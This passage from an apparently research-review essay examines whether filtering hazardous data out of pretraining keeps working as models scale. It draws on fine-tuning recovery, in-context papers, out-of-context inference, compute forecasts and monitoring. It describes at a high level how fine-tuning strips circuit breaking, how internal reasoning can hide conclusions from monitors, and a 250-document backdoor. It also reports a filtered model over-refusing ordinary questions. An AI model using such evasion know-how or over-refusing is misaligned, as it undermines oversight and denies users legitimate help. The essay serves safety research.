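T ∝ N · N^(−b) = N^(1−b)

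If b is less than 1, a larger model needs more text to recover, even though this text is a smaller fraction of what it trained on. If b is more than 1, it needs less text. Glarou and Jaggi's figures for filtered models give a b of about 1.1, which is hard to distinguish from 1, the value at which models of every size need the same amount.

Roland and colleagues instead fine-tuned filtered models of every size, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, on the same amount of new text, about half a million tokens from each missing subject. They then measured how much of the gap closed. The smallest models recovered a lot, but the same text restored less as model size increased. In the largest models, the compute ratio after fine-tuning was close to what it had been before.

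They expected this, because half a million tokens is a smaller fraction of a larger model's training data. Its share of the specialist text matters even more than its share of the whole. The 50-million-parameter baseline was trained on about 2.4 million tokens on each subject, so the new text equalled more than a fifth of that. The 5-billion-parameter baseline was trained on about 250 million tokens per subject, so the same amount of new text equalled only 0.2%, and the larger filtered model had a much bigger gap to close with it.

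### Matching the loss without learning the subject

Model size can't explain why these results disagree. Shilov's 254-million-parameter model needed 85 million tokens to recover, while Glarou and Jaggi's 224-million-parameter model needed 0.12 million, about 700 times fewer. Shilov used more tokens per update, but the number of updates still differs about a hundredfold (325 against 3).

| Study | Filtered model | New text | Share of pretraining | Result |
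|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, biothreat-related biology | 305 million tokens, including a repeat | 0.055% | Still well below the unfiltered model on test questions |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million, biology | 85 to 92 million | 2.3% to 2.5% | Matched its loss on Wikipedia biology |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion; cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp | 0.5 million per subject, repeated many times | 0.0005% | Little of the gap closed |
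| *DETER* | 1.03 billion, medicine | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Matched its loss on biomedical papers |

The most likely explanation is what each unfiltered model was trained on. Shilov's was trained on Wikipedia's biology articles and tested on more of them, so a filtered model had to learn what those articles contain to match it. Glarou and Jaggi's was trained on medical web pages but tested on research papers, which have abstracts, section headings, citations and statistics. A model can learn a format in a few updates, and fine-tuning gave the filtered model practice at predicting this kind of writing, while the unfiltered model got none.

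The amounts involved support this. At the length of the papers in O'Brien's collection, 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers. The unfiltered 1.03-billion-parameter model had trained on about a billion tokens of strongly medical web pages. Sixteen papers can't replace that much text, but they didn't have to, because the filtered model's loss on PubMed papers started only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's.

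Glarou and Jaggi also tested whether the recovered models at the three smaller sizes could answer medical questions. They measured the loss on the text of the correct answer, without showing the model the other options. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on these answers was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning. When its loss on PubMed papers matched the unfiltered model's, the gap on answers was 1.54. This means each token of a correct answer was, on average, between four and five times less likely than in the unfiltered model. The two smaller models didn't improve at answering either.

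So 0.10 million tokens is enough for parity on one kind of text, but restoring medical ability must take more. Roland and colleagues guarded against the same problem by including general research papers, prepared in the same way as the specialist ones, in every model's training text. Their filtered models had already learned the format of a paper, so new papers could help only through their content, except for Lisp, which consists of code. This may be why half a million tokens restored so little at 5 billion parameters when a fifth as much achieved parity in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model.

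O'Brien's measure is the most demanding in the table because it tests knowledge of particular facts instead of measuring loss. Token counts aren't directly comparable between Glarou and Jaggi's experiment and Roland's, because the amount of repetition differs. Glarou and Jaggi's models saw each paper once, while Roland's could train on their small sample up to 200 times, stopping when loss on unseen text no longer improved.

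Comparisons of unlearning methods also require care. In Rathi and Radford's tests at 1.8 billion parameters, a document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, and a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, RMU appears slightly stronger than filtering, but they applied it on top of a filtered model. It increased the training needed for recovery by less than 50% at every size.

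The fine-tuning results give mixed evidence about the risk from hazardous papers that a filter misses. If a larger filtered model could learn a dangerous subject from a fixed handful of papers, a filter that missed a similar handful would be just as bad. The medical answers cast doubt on whether Glarou and Jaggi's result shows this kind of learning. Fine-tuning also favours learning more than pretraining does, because the new papers arrive together at the end, with no web text in between to overwrite them, so papers scattered through trillions of pretraining tokens should teach less.

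### Training against the subject

Glarou and Jaggi wanted to know whether a developer could make the subject harder to relearn by using the text that the filter had removed. In their method, the model trains on the filtered corpus as usual. After every 50 ordinary updates, it gets one update on strongly medical pages, with the goal reversed. For a token x and the text before it, the reversed update minimises

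log p(x | preceding text)

so training makes the correct next token less likely instead of more likely. Ordinary training in between repairs the damage to general English. The extra updates add about 2% to the compute, and the method needs roughly a third to a half more memory, because the two kinds of training keep separate running records of past changes. When the researchers let them share these records, the damage spread from medicine to biology.

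The method uses the classifier at two thresholds. For filtering, the developer wants high recall, and the filter caught 99% of medical documents at 45% precision. For the reversed updates, including a harmless page is worse than missing a medical one, because the model would learn to do badly on harmless text. The researchers therefore used only the pages the classifier scored as most medical, with 94% precision and 51% recall.

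This suppression changed how the cost of recovery depends on size:

| Parameters | Tokens to recover, filtering alone | Tokens to recover, with suppression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3-fold |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4-fold |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14-fold |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20-fold |

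With suppression, the amount of text needed to regain the capability stays between 0.01% and 0.02% of pretraining, so it grows roughly in proportion to the training run. When Glarou and Jaggi instead applied reversed training to the finished 521-million-parameter model, using the same medical pages, the amount of text needed rose by only 6%. They don't explain why spreading reversed training through pretraining works so much better.

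The 20-fold figure warrants some caution because it is based on the same loss on PubMed papers as before, and 2.09 million tokens is still only about 340 papers. The researchers also used a milder setting at the largest size than at the other three, and they pretrained each model only once. Some damage spread to biology, the neighbouring subject. At 1.03 billion parameters, the loss on biology answers was 0.59 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 above it for filtering alone.

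In longer runs on the two largest models, with up to 16 million tokens, the suppressed models stayed worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones. But by the end they were no worse than models trained with token filtering. Suppression may therefore slow relearning considerably but offer little more protection than token filtering against someone who keeps training the model. Nobody has yet combined the two methods, though the researchers suggest trying this next.

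### Text supplied in the prompt

A user can give a model information in the prompt without changing its parameters. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. They instructed Claude to write questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when they could see the abstract.

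Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how a model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking did much worse even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking partly cover each other's weaknesses, but every combination of defences failed when the team fine-tuned the models and then also supplied the abstract.

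All these models had 6.9 billion parameters, so the test didn't measure the effect of size. Including larger models wouldn't have revealed much either. If a non-expert can easily answer a question with the abstract at hand, a modest model will probably get it right too, which leaves a much better model little room to improve. A more capable model's advantage should appear when the supplied text doesn't contain the answer, and the model has to reconcile several papers, notice a step missing from a paper, or explain why a result failed to replicate.

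O'Brien and colleagues played down the risk from search tools because a user could run the same search. That is a good argument if finding a paper is the hard part, but if using it is harder, the argument is weak and gets weaker as models improve. A programmer can look up any documentation, yet still gains a lot from a model that reads it, writes the code and fixes the errors. The experts Anthropic consulted about Claude Opus 4 thought most of the danger lay in this kind of long, failure-prone work. For similar reasons, Jerry Wei expected tools to make filtering less reliable.

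How much text a model can take in at once matters too. Some current models accept a million tokens, enough for about 160 papers of the length in O'Brien's collection, or ten times the text that brought Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model to parity. A small model may get little out of 160 papers at once. The most important measurement missing here is probably whether a large filtered model can learn enough from them to do an expert's work on the subject. A developer that already had a filtered model and its unfiltered twin could measure this without any new pretraining.

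Readers of a post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues discussed whether filtering is still useful once models can learn a subject from the prompt. One reply argued that it is, because the developer of a closed model can inspect the text that users supply and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. Supplying a subject in the prompt also takes more computation than having it in the parameters, because the model may have to read millions of tokens first. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage for closed models, since a company could connect its filtered model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users and withhold the database from everyone else.

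Neither benefit applies to open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can give it any text without being monitored, and can first fine-tune it to remove circuit breaking.

### Inference from permitted text

A model might also regain a missing fact without anyone supplying it. In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses information from its training that isn't in the prompt, in a way that no training example demonstrated. Berglund and colleagues introduced the term in *Taken out of context* (2023). They trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, one of which always answers in German, without any examples of the chatbots' answers. When asked to respond as that chatbot, some of the models answered in German. The models needed many rewordings of the description to do this, and larger models did better.

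In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues asked whether a model could piece together a fact that a developer had filtered out of its training data, using hints that remained in many separate documents. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then say that the city was Paris, without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated facts.

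Both experiments used simple facts and hints that the researchers placed deliberately, whereas a filtered corpus contains whatever hints the filter left. The dependence on size is still a concern, because a filter that removes every explicit statement of a fact might be enough for a small model but not for a large one.

Rathi and Radford cite the two papers as a reason to doubt that loss masking stops a model from learning about the medical tokens left in its input. Their fine-tuning results are consistent with that doubt. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed about four times as many tokens to recover as the one trained with loss masking. The masked model seems to have learned some medicine before fine-tuning, although it may only have been more familiar with the words.

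A stronger worry is that a capable model could deliberately rederive a subject that was removed from its training data. Developers want to keep general chemistry and biology, which explain why particular methods work. An expert who had never read about a given method might work it out from these principles, so a model with an expert's abilities might too. Stricter filtering to prevent this would face Jerry Wei's objection that it makes models less useful to scientists.

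A filtered model cannot rederive isolated experimental results, because nobody can deduce them. Even when a result can be deduced, a long argument fails if any step is wrong. With ten steps, a model that has an 80% chance of getting each one right succeeds about 11% of the time, and raising that chance to 95% raises the success rate to about 60%. A moderate improvement in reasoning could therefore make rederivation dependable where it had rarely worked before, and this change would be hard to predict from experiments on weaker models.

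The filtering experiments could hardly have detected a model rederiving what was filtered out. Loss measures only a model's immediate predictions, without any reasoning first. O'Brien's models answered single questions and had no training as assistants, and Rathi and Radford's chat models had at most 1.8 billion parameters. Current reasoning models can work on a problem for thousands of tokens before answering. A filtered reasoning model might have a high loss on virology papers and still reach many of their conclusions when asked.

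### Could filtering work better and then worse?

Rathi and Radford's conjecture of "U-shaped" scaling combines these worries, since a capable enough model could learn from a few samples the filter missed or from a few examples in the prompt. They suggest it might "grok" the dangerous capability, which in machine learning means moving, often suddenly, from memorising examples to learning the rule behind them.

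Some simple arithmetic shows how both halves of the conjecture could be true. Let K be the amount by which specialist text lowers an unfiltered model's loss on the forget domain, and let q be the share of this that a filtered model regains from missed data and inference. The gap between them is

gap = K · (1 − q)

A larger model learns more from specialist text, so K rises with size, but there is only so much to learn and it eventually levels off. If q starts near zero and rises later, the gap first widens and then narrows. The values here are invented:

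| Parameters | K | q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 5% | 0.38 |
| 10 billion | 0.70 | 10% | 0.63 |
| 100 billion | 0.90 | 30% | 0.63 |
| 1 trillion | 1.00 | 70% | 0.30 |

Filtering becomes more effective between the first two sizes, so someone who tested only those would conclude that it improves with scale. The gap stops widening once 1 − q shrinks proportionally at least as fast as K grows. In terms of the compute slowdown, the trend reverses only if the filtered model's loss starts falling faster with compute, by enough to narrow the unfiltered model's lead. None of the published curves shows this, but they stop at 5 billion parameters.

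Some evidence suggests that q could rise. Gu's small models learned a simple procedure from fewer than 3,500 examples, and Huang's larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones kept forgetting. But q may stay low for isolated experimental results, for the same reason that loss on them may level off at a high value. A reversal therefore seems more plausible for planning and troubleshooting, and a test of facts alone could miss it.

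Fine-tuning could give an early sign. If larger filtered models already have most of what they need, they should require less new text than smaller ones to restore real ability, not just the loss. Glarou and Jaggi's method could test this with a stricter criterion, such as parity on medical answers.

Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would remain useful even after a reversal. An unfiltered model can give a dangerous answer in a few lines, whereas a filtered one would first have to reason at length about the subject. A monitoring classifier would then have much more text to check, so disguising the request would help the user less. Filtering may also make refusal training more effective. When they trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions, the model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable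 increase in refusals of ordinary questions. However, the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

The researchers attribute the benefit to the fact that a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. If they are right, the benefit might fade once a user supplies the missing text, although they did not test this.

The argument about monitoring depends on the model writing out its reasoning. Treutlein's model named Paris without any visible steps, and if larger models do more of this inference internally, a monitor will see only the conclusion. The written reasoning might also be ordinary biology until the last few lines. Even so, a long derivation is easier to catch than a memorised answer, so filtering makes a closed model easier to monitor. This advantage doesn't apply to an open-weight model, because only the person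 asking the question reads the reasoning.

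## Can anyone forecast whether filtering will stay adequate?

Nobody can yet forecast with much confidence whether filtering will stay adequate. A forecast would have to combine the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, the growth of training compute and text, the share of hazardous text that future filters will catch, and a law relating missed data and model size to what a model can do. Published estimates are good enough to calculate with only for the growth of compute and text.

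The simplest forecasting formula is

E = C / S

where C is the filtered model's training compute, S is its compute slowdown on the hazardous subject, and E is the compute of an unfiltered model that predicts text on the subject equally well. If an unfiltered model becomes dangerous at a compute of C*, filtering is adequate as long as E stays below C*.

### The four inputs

Developers define danger in terms of uplift. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use CBRN weapons. One way to test for this is to have novices simulate the main steps of an attack, with and without a model, and compare their success rates. No one has worked out what loss or amount of compute corresponds to a given result on such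 a test, so C* is unknown.

Measuring progress towards the threshold is also hard. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no scale of AI capability on which each extra unit means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. A developer doesn't need such a scale to judge whether a model is past the danger level, because that only requires ranking models. Predicting when a trend will reach that level is much harder without one.

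The growth of compute is better understood. Mohri and two colleagues at Stanford cite an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest pretraining runs, and a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. That is roughly threefold growth a year.

The supply of text may not keep up with computing power. Compute-optimal training with 10²⁹ operations would take about 580 trillion tokens, and the same paper estimates that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion. Developers would probably have to repeat text or generate more of it. Gu and colleagues note that developers already reword knowledge-dense text several times to help models learn it. If the filter misses a virology paper and the developer then repeats or rewords it, the model gets several more chances to learn from it.

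No developer has published the recall of its successive filters. Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest that a bigger classifier is only slightly better, since nearly quadrupling its size raised its F1 score on web pages from 0.877 to 0.894. Errors in the reference labels probably held the scores down, so the real improvement may have been larger.

The closest thing to a law is Gu's relation between model size and how often a fact must appear for the model to learn it, which covers isolated facts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, an August 2026 review by 22 researchers, says it is unclear whether larger models, which are more sample-efficient, need increasingly extensive filtering. A forecast would be useful because, according to the review, a developer may not find out that its filtering was inadequate until the end of a long training run, and might then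 have to retrain from scratch.

### A model trained with 10²⁶ operations

Compute-optimal training uses 20 tokens per parameter, so C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². A model trained with 10²⁶ operations therefore has about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of text. Suppose that filtering slows it down by as much as it slowed Rathi and Radford's largest models on medicine. With token removal,

E = 10²⁶ / 7,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10²², so N = √(E / 120) ≈ 11 billion

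With document filtering,

E = 10²⁶ / 30 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴, so N ≈ 170 billion

A model of nearly a trillion parameters trained with token removal would predict medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 11 billion. O'Brien's unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained with about twice as much compute as that ordinary model, yet it scored barely higher on questions about hazardous biology than a strategy of always choosing the longest answer.

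Rathi and Radford's largest model used about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, so the calculation extrapolates their result across a 250,000-fold increase in compute.

The slowdown might also keep growing. For document filtering, it reached 30x after compute grew nearly 900-fold. Since 30 is the square root of 900, the slowdown can't have grown much faster than the square root of compute, unless filtering made the smallest model better at medicine. A more cautious assumption is that it grows as the fourth root of compute (C^0.25) from the largest tested model onward.

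That growth would eventually stop if the filter's recall stayed fixed. Under the ceiling derived earlier, a filter that misses a random 2% of hazardous text can produce at most a 2,500-fold slowdown.

The worst case for filtering is that a constant number of documents is enough to teach the subject. If hazardous text makes up 0.1% of an 18-trillion-token corpus, a filter with 98% recall would miss about 365 million tokens. That is nearly 900 times the text in the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly's experiments. If 250 documents were also enough to teach the subject, filtering would have almost no effect.

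| Assumption | Slowdown at 10²⁶ operations | Equivalent unfiltered model at 10²⁶ | Equivalent unfiltered model at 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token removal, constant slowdown | 7,000 | 11 billion parameters | 350 billion |
| Document filtering, constant slowdown | 30 | 170 billion | 5.3 trillion |
| Token removal, growing slowdown | 160,000 | 2.3 billion | 31 billion |
| Document filtering, growing slowdown | 680 | 35 billion | 470 billion |
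| Recall fixed at 98%, random misses | at most 2,500 | at least 18 billion | at least 580 billion |
| A constant number of documents is enough | about 1 | 910 billion | 29 trillion |

The equivalent model gets bigger in every row, including the two where the slowdown keeps growing. Whether this matters depends on the size at which unfiltered models become dangerous, which is unknown. If that size is 100 billion parameters, document filtering with a constant slowdown already fails at 10²⁶ operations, and only token removal with a growing slowdown is still adequate at 10²⁹. If it is 10 billion, token removal with a growing slowdown is the only adequate method even at 10²⁶. If it is a trillion, a developer wouldn't need a filter at 10²⁶.

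The last row is unlikely for a broad subject. Rathi and Radford's document filter missed so many partly medical pages that their largest model must have trained on hundreds of millions of medical tokens, yet the model still fell 30-fold behind. If a small, constant amount of text were enough to learn a subject, the model would have kept up. A narrow procedure that a few documents describe in full could be different.

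All these equivalences are also based on loss, and models with equal loss can differ in ability. The filtered 910-billion-parameter model would reason, write code and read papers far better than an 11-billion-parameter model, even if the two predicted medical text equally well. It could probably also do much more with a few good papers. The table is therefore closer to a lower limit on the danger than to a central estimate.

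### Why small test models can mislead

Gu and colleagues warn that, because of the thresholds they found, small models may give "little to no predictive signal" about how well larger ones will learn from a small domain. Testing a filter on small models and extending the trend, the natural approach for a developer, may therefore be unreliable.

Even a short extrapolation can fail. In one experiment, researchers fitted a power law to the amount of training a 70-million-parameter model needed at mixing ratios of 0.3 and above, then used it to predict the amount needed at 0.25. The model needed 2.9 times as much training as predicted. The prediction made learning look easier than it was, but someone extending a trend upwards from models that had learned nothing would make the opposite mistake.

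Labelling is another weak point, because the developer of the most capable model has no more capable model to label its data. To test how much this matters, Rathi and Radford built weak classifiers on a 13-million-parameter model and used their labels to train a classifier built on a 224-million-parameter model. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak labels it had learned from when labelling individual tokens, but it was consistently worse than the weak classifier when labelling whole documents.

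That is encouraging for token filtering, although medical terms are fairly easy to recognise. Developers would need the same result for text whose danger only an expert would notice. The experiment tested the classifiers' accuracy but didn't train larger models on text filtered with them.

### Algorithms that learn more from the same text

A model can also learn more without getting larger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art.

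That total includes training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Another commenter in that forum thread points out that "most" doesn't rule out the largest models having used more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much, as reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

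Suppose a new training method lets a model learn from one example what used to take three. The model then learns as much from the hazardous data the filter misses as it would previously have learned from three times the amount, even though the model, the corpus and the filter's recall are unchanged. To offset this, the developer would have to cut the misses by two-thirds, by raising recall from 98% to about 99.3%. A developer that reviews its filter only when it trains a larger model wouldn't realise this was necessary.

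We can estimate how much time a slowdown buys. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a single scale, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If compute also grows threefold a year, effective compute grows about 18-fold. Call this yearly growth factor G. If unfiltered models become dangerous in a given year, filtered models with a constant slowdown S follow after

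delay = ln S / ln G years

| Slowdown | Compute grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 6-fold | Both (18-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.1 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 2,500 | 7.1 years | 4.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 7,000 | 8.1 years | 4.9 years | 3.1 years |

The formula for the delay doesn't contain the danger threshold, C*, so a developer can estimate the delay without knowing C*. But the developer can't tell from the formula when the delay will start.

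If the slowdown grew as the fourth root of effective compute, each delay would be a third longer. The formula also assumes that new algorithms help filtered and unfiltered models equally on the hazardous subject. A filtered model has only rare text on the subject, so methods that learn more from rare text could shrink the slowdown itself. The sixfold estimate comes from general benchmarks, so it doesn't directly measure this effect.

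Small experiments may not reveal such methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes algorithmic improvements that help little or even do harm at low compute but become valuable in large runs. In one made-up example, a method improves efficiency by 10% at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. The largest model in Roland and colleagues' filtering experiments used about 3 × 10²¹, so even a test of that size could miss much of a new method's effect in a full-size run.

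Loss is also becoming a less complete guide to a model's capability. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

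Loss can also fall faster without capabilities improving faster. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in capabilities.

The Sonnet example is the more worrying of the two for filtering. Reinforcement learning on general science could make a filtered model much better at using the virology it had picked up without changing its loss on virology. Most experiments on filtering and model size would not detect this improvement.

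### Why quality filters stop helping

Developers also filter text for quality, and these filters may lose their value as compute grows. Mohri's team took random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared models trained on a whole sample with models trained on filtered versions of it. The filters ranged from a simple check for English to a full pipeline that kept only 2.1% of the text. The team trained each model long enough to find its best loss, often repeating the text many times.

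On a sample of 670 million tokens, the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than with unfiltered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough training, did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. The researchers then varied sample and model size to estimate how much compute it would take for unfiltered text to give better results on a full archive of 240 trillion tokens. Two extrapolation methods gave about 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times the compute of the largest runs the researchers cite, and ten times what is forecast by 2030.

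Small models would have been misleading here too. At 80 million parameters, unfiltered text eventually gave better results than filtered text on the smallest sample, but never on the largest. Unfiltered text overtook filtered text more easily as models grew.

Filters for hazardous data will not necessarily stop working at 10³⁰ operations. A quality filter is meant to improve the model, so it fails when the discarded text turns out to be useful, whereas a hazard filter is meant to discard useful text to make the model worse at one subject. If virology papers teach a large model a lot of virology, removing them still has a large effect.

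The result is still relevant to data that a filter misses, because it shows that large models can learn from poor text. Mohri's team added documents with their words shuffled into random order, up to eight times as much as the original text. The smallest model got worse. The 330-million-parameter model, after enough training, did better with most of these mixtures than with the original text alone. The researchers suggest that related words, such as "France" and "Paris", still appear in the same document after shuffling, and that a large model can use this.

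If fragments of a hazardous document survive filtering, a large model could learn something from them in the same way. This may be one more reason to replace hazardous tokens with a placeholder instead of leaving them in the input, though the remaining words would still appear together.

Hazard filtering could also become harder if developers stopped using quality filters. One of the standard quality filters in the study keeps 13% of the raw web text, so without it a hazard filter would have to screen nearly eight times as much. If the junk pages contained as high a share of hazardous documents as the rest, a hazard filter with the same recall could miss up to eight times as many. Recall might also fall, because slang, machine translations and badly scanned pages look little like the documents that a classifier typically learns from.

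These results are limited to models of up to 7 billion parameters, with every parameter active on every token, trained without reinforcement learning. Mohri's team also expects confidently wrong text to do lasting harm, unlike text that is merely messy. But their fits covered a roughly 15-fold range of sample sizes and several model sizes, and their two extrapolation methods agreed, while no one has comparable results for hazardous data.

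### Measurements that would give an early warning

A developer could learn a lot by planting harmless invented facts and procedures in every full-size training run. Some would appear once, others 10, 100 or 1,000 times. After training, the developer would test which ones the model learned. With 100 items at each frequency and 100 tokens per item, this would add about 11 million tokens, less than a millionth of an 18-trillion-token corpus.

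The rarest items that a model reliably learns would show how sensitive it is to hazardous documents that the filter misses, whether that sensitivity comes from its size, its algorithms or its training text. If one generation of models learned items that appear 100 times and the next learned items that appear 10 times in a corpus of the same size, each missed document would matter more, and the developer would know it had to improve the filter before the next run. Procedures would be more important to track than other items.

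Recall needs regular measurement too, on the text that a developer really trains on. One approach borrows a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that two very different filters scan the same text and, after human reviewers have set aside the false alarms, the first has caught 9,800 hazardous documents and the second 9,500, with 9,400 in common. The first filter alone caught 400 and the second alone caught 100. If their misses are independent, the number that both missed is about

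400 × 100 / 9,400 ≈ 4

Real filters tend to miss the same odd documents, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. If the estimate rose from one web crawl to the next, that would still be a warning that hazardous text was changing faster than the filters.

The most direct approach is to measure dangerous ability itself. A developer could test each filtered model after all its training, with refusals removed and search tools available, on tasks such as working out why an experiment failed, and compare the results with those of its older, unfiltered models. If this year's filtered model performs like an unfiltered model from three years earlier, and next year's performs like one from two years earlier, the delay from filtering is shrinking. This comparison also includes gains from reinforcement learning, which loss would not reflect.

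Tracking the probability that models give to individual correct answers could provide earlier warning than an overall score. If that probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand over two generations, the score hasn't changed, but the next model may be close to a threshold.

Running these tests at intervals during training would partly solve the problem of finding out too late. If a model halfway through its run already does as well on the hazardous subject as the previous filtered model did at the end, the developer can stop and improve the filter, saving the other half of the compute. The developer would probably then have to restart training from the beginning, because Rathi and Radford found that filtering works much less well when it starts partway through.
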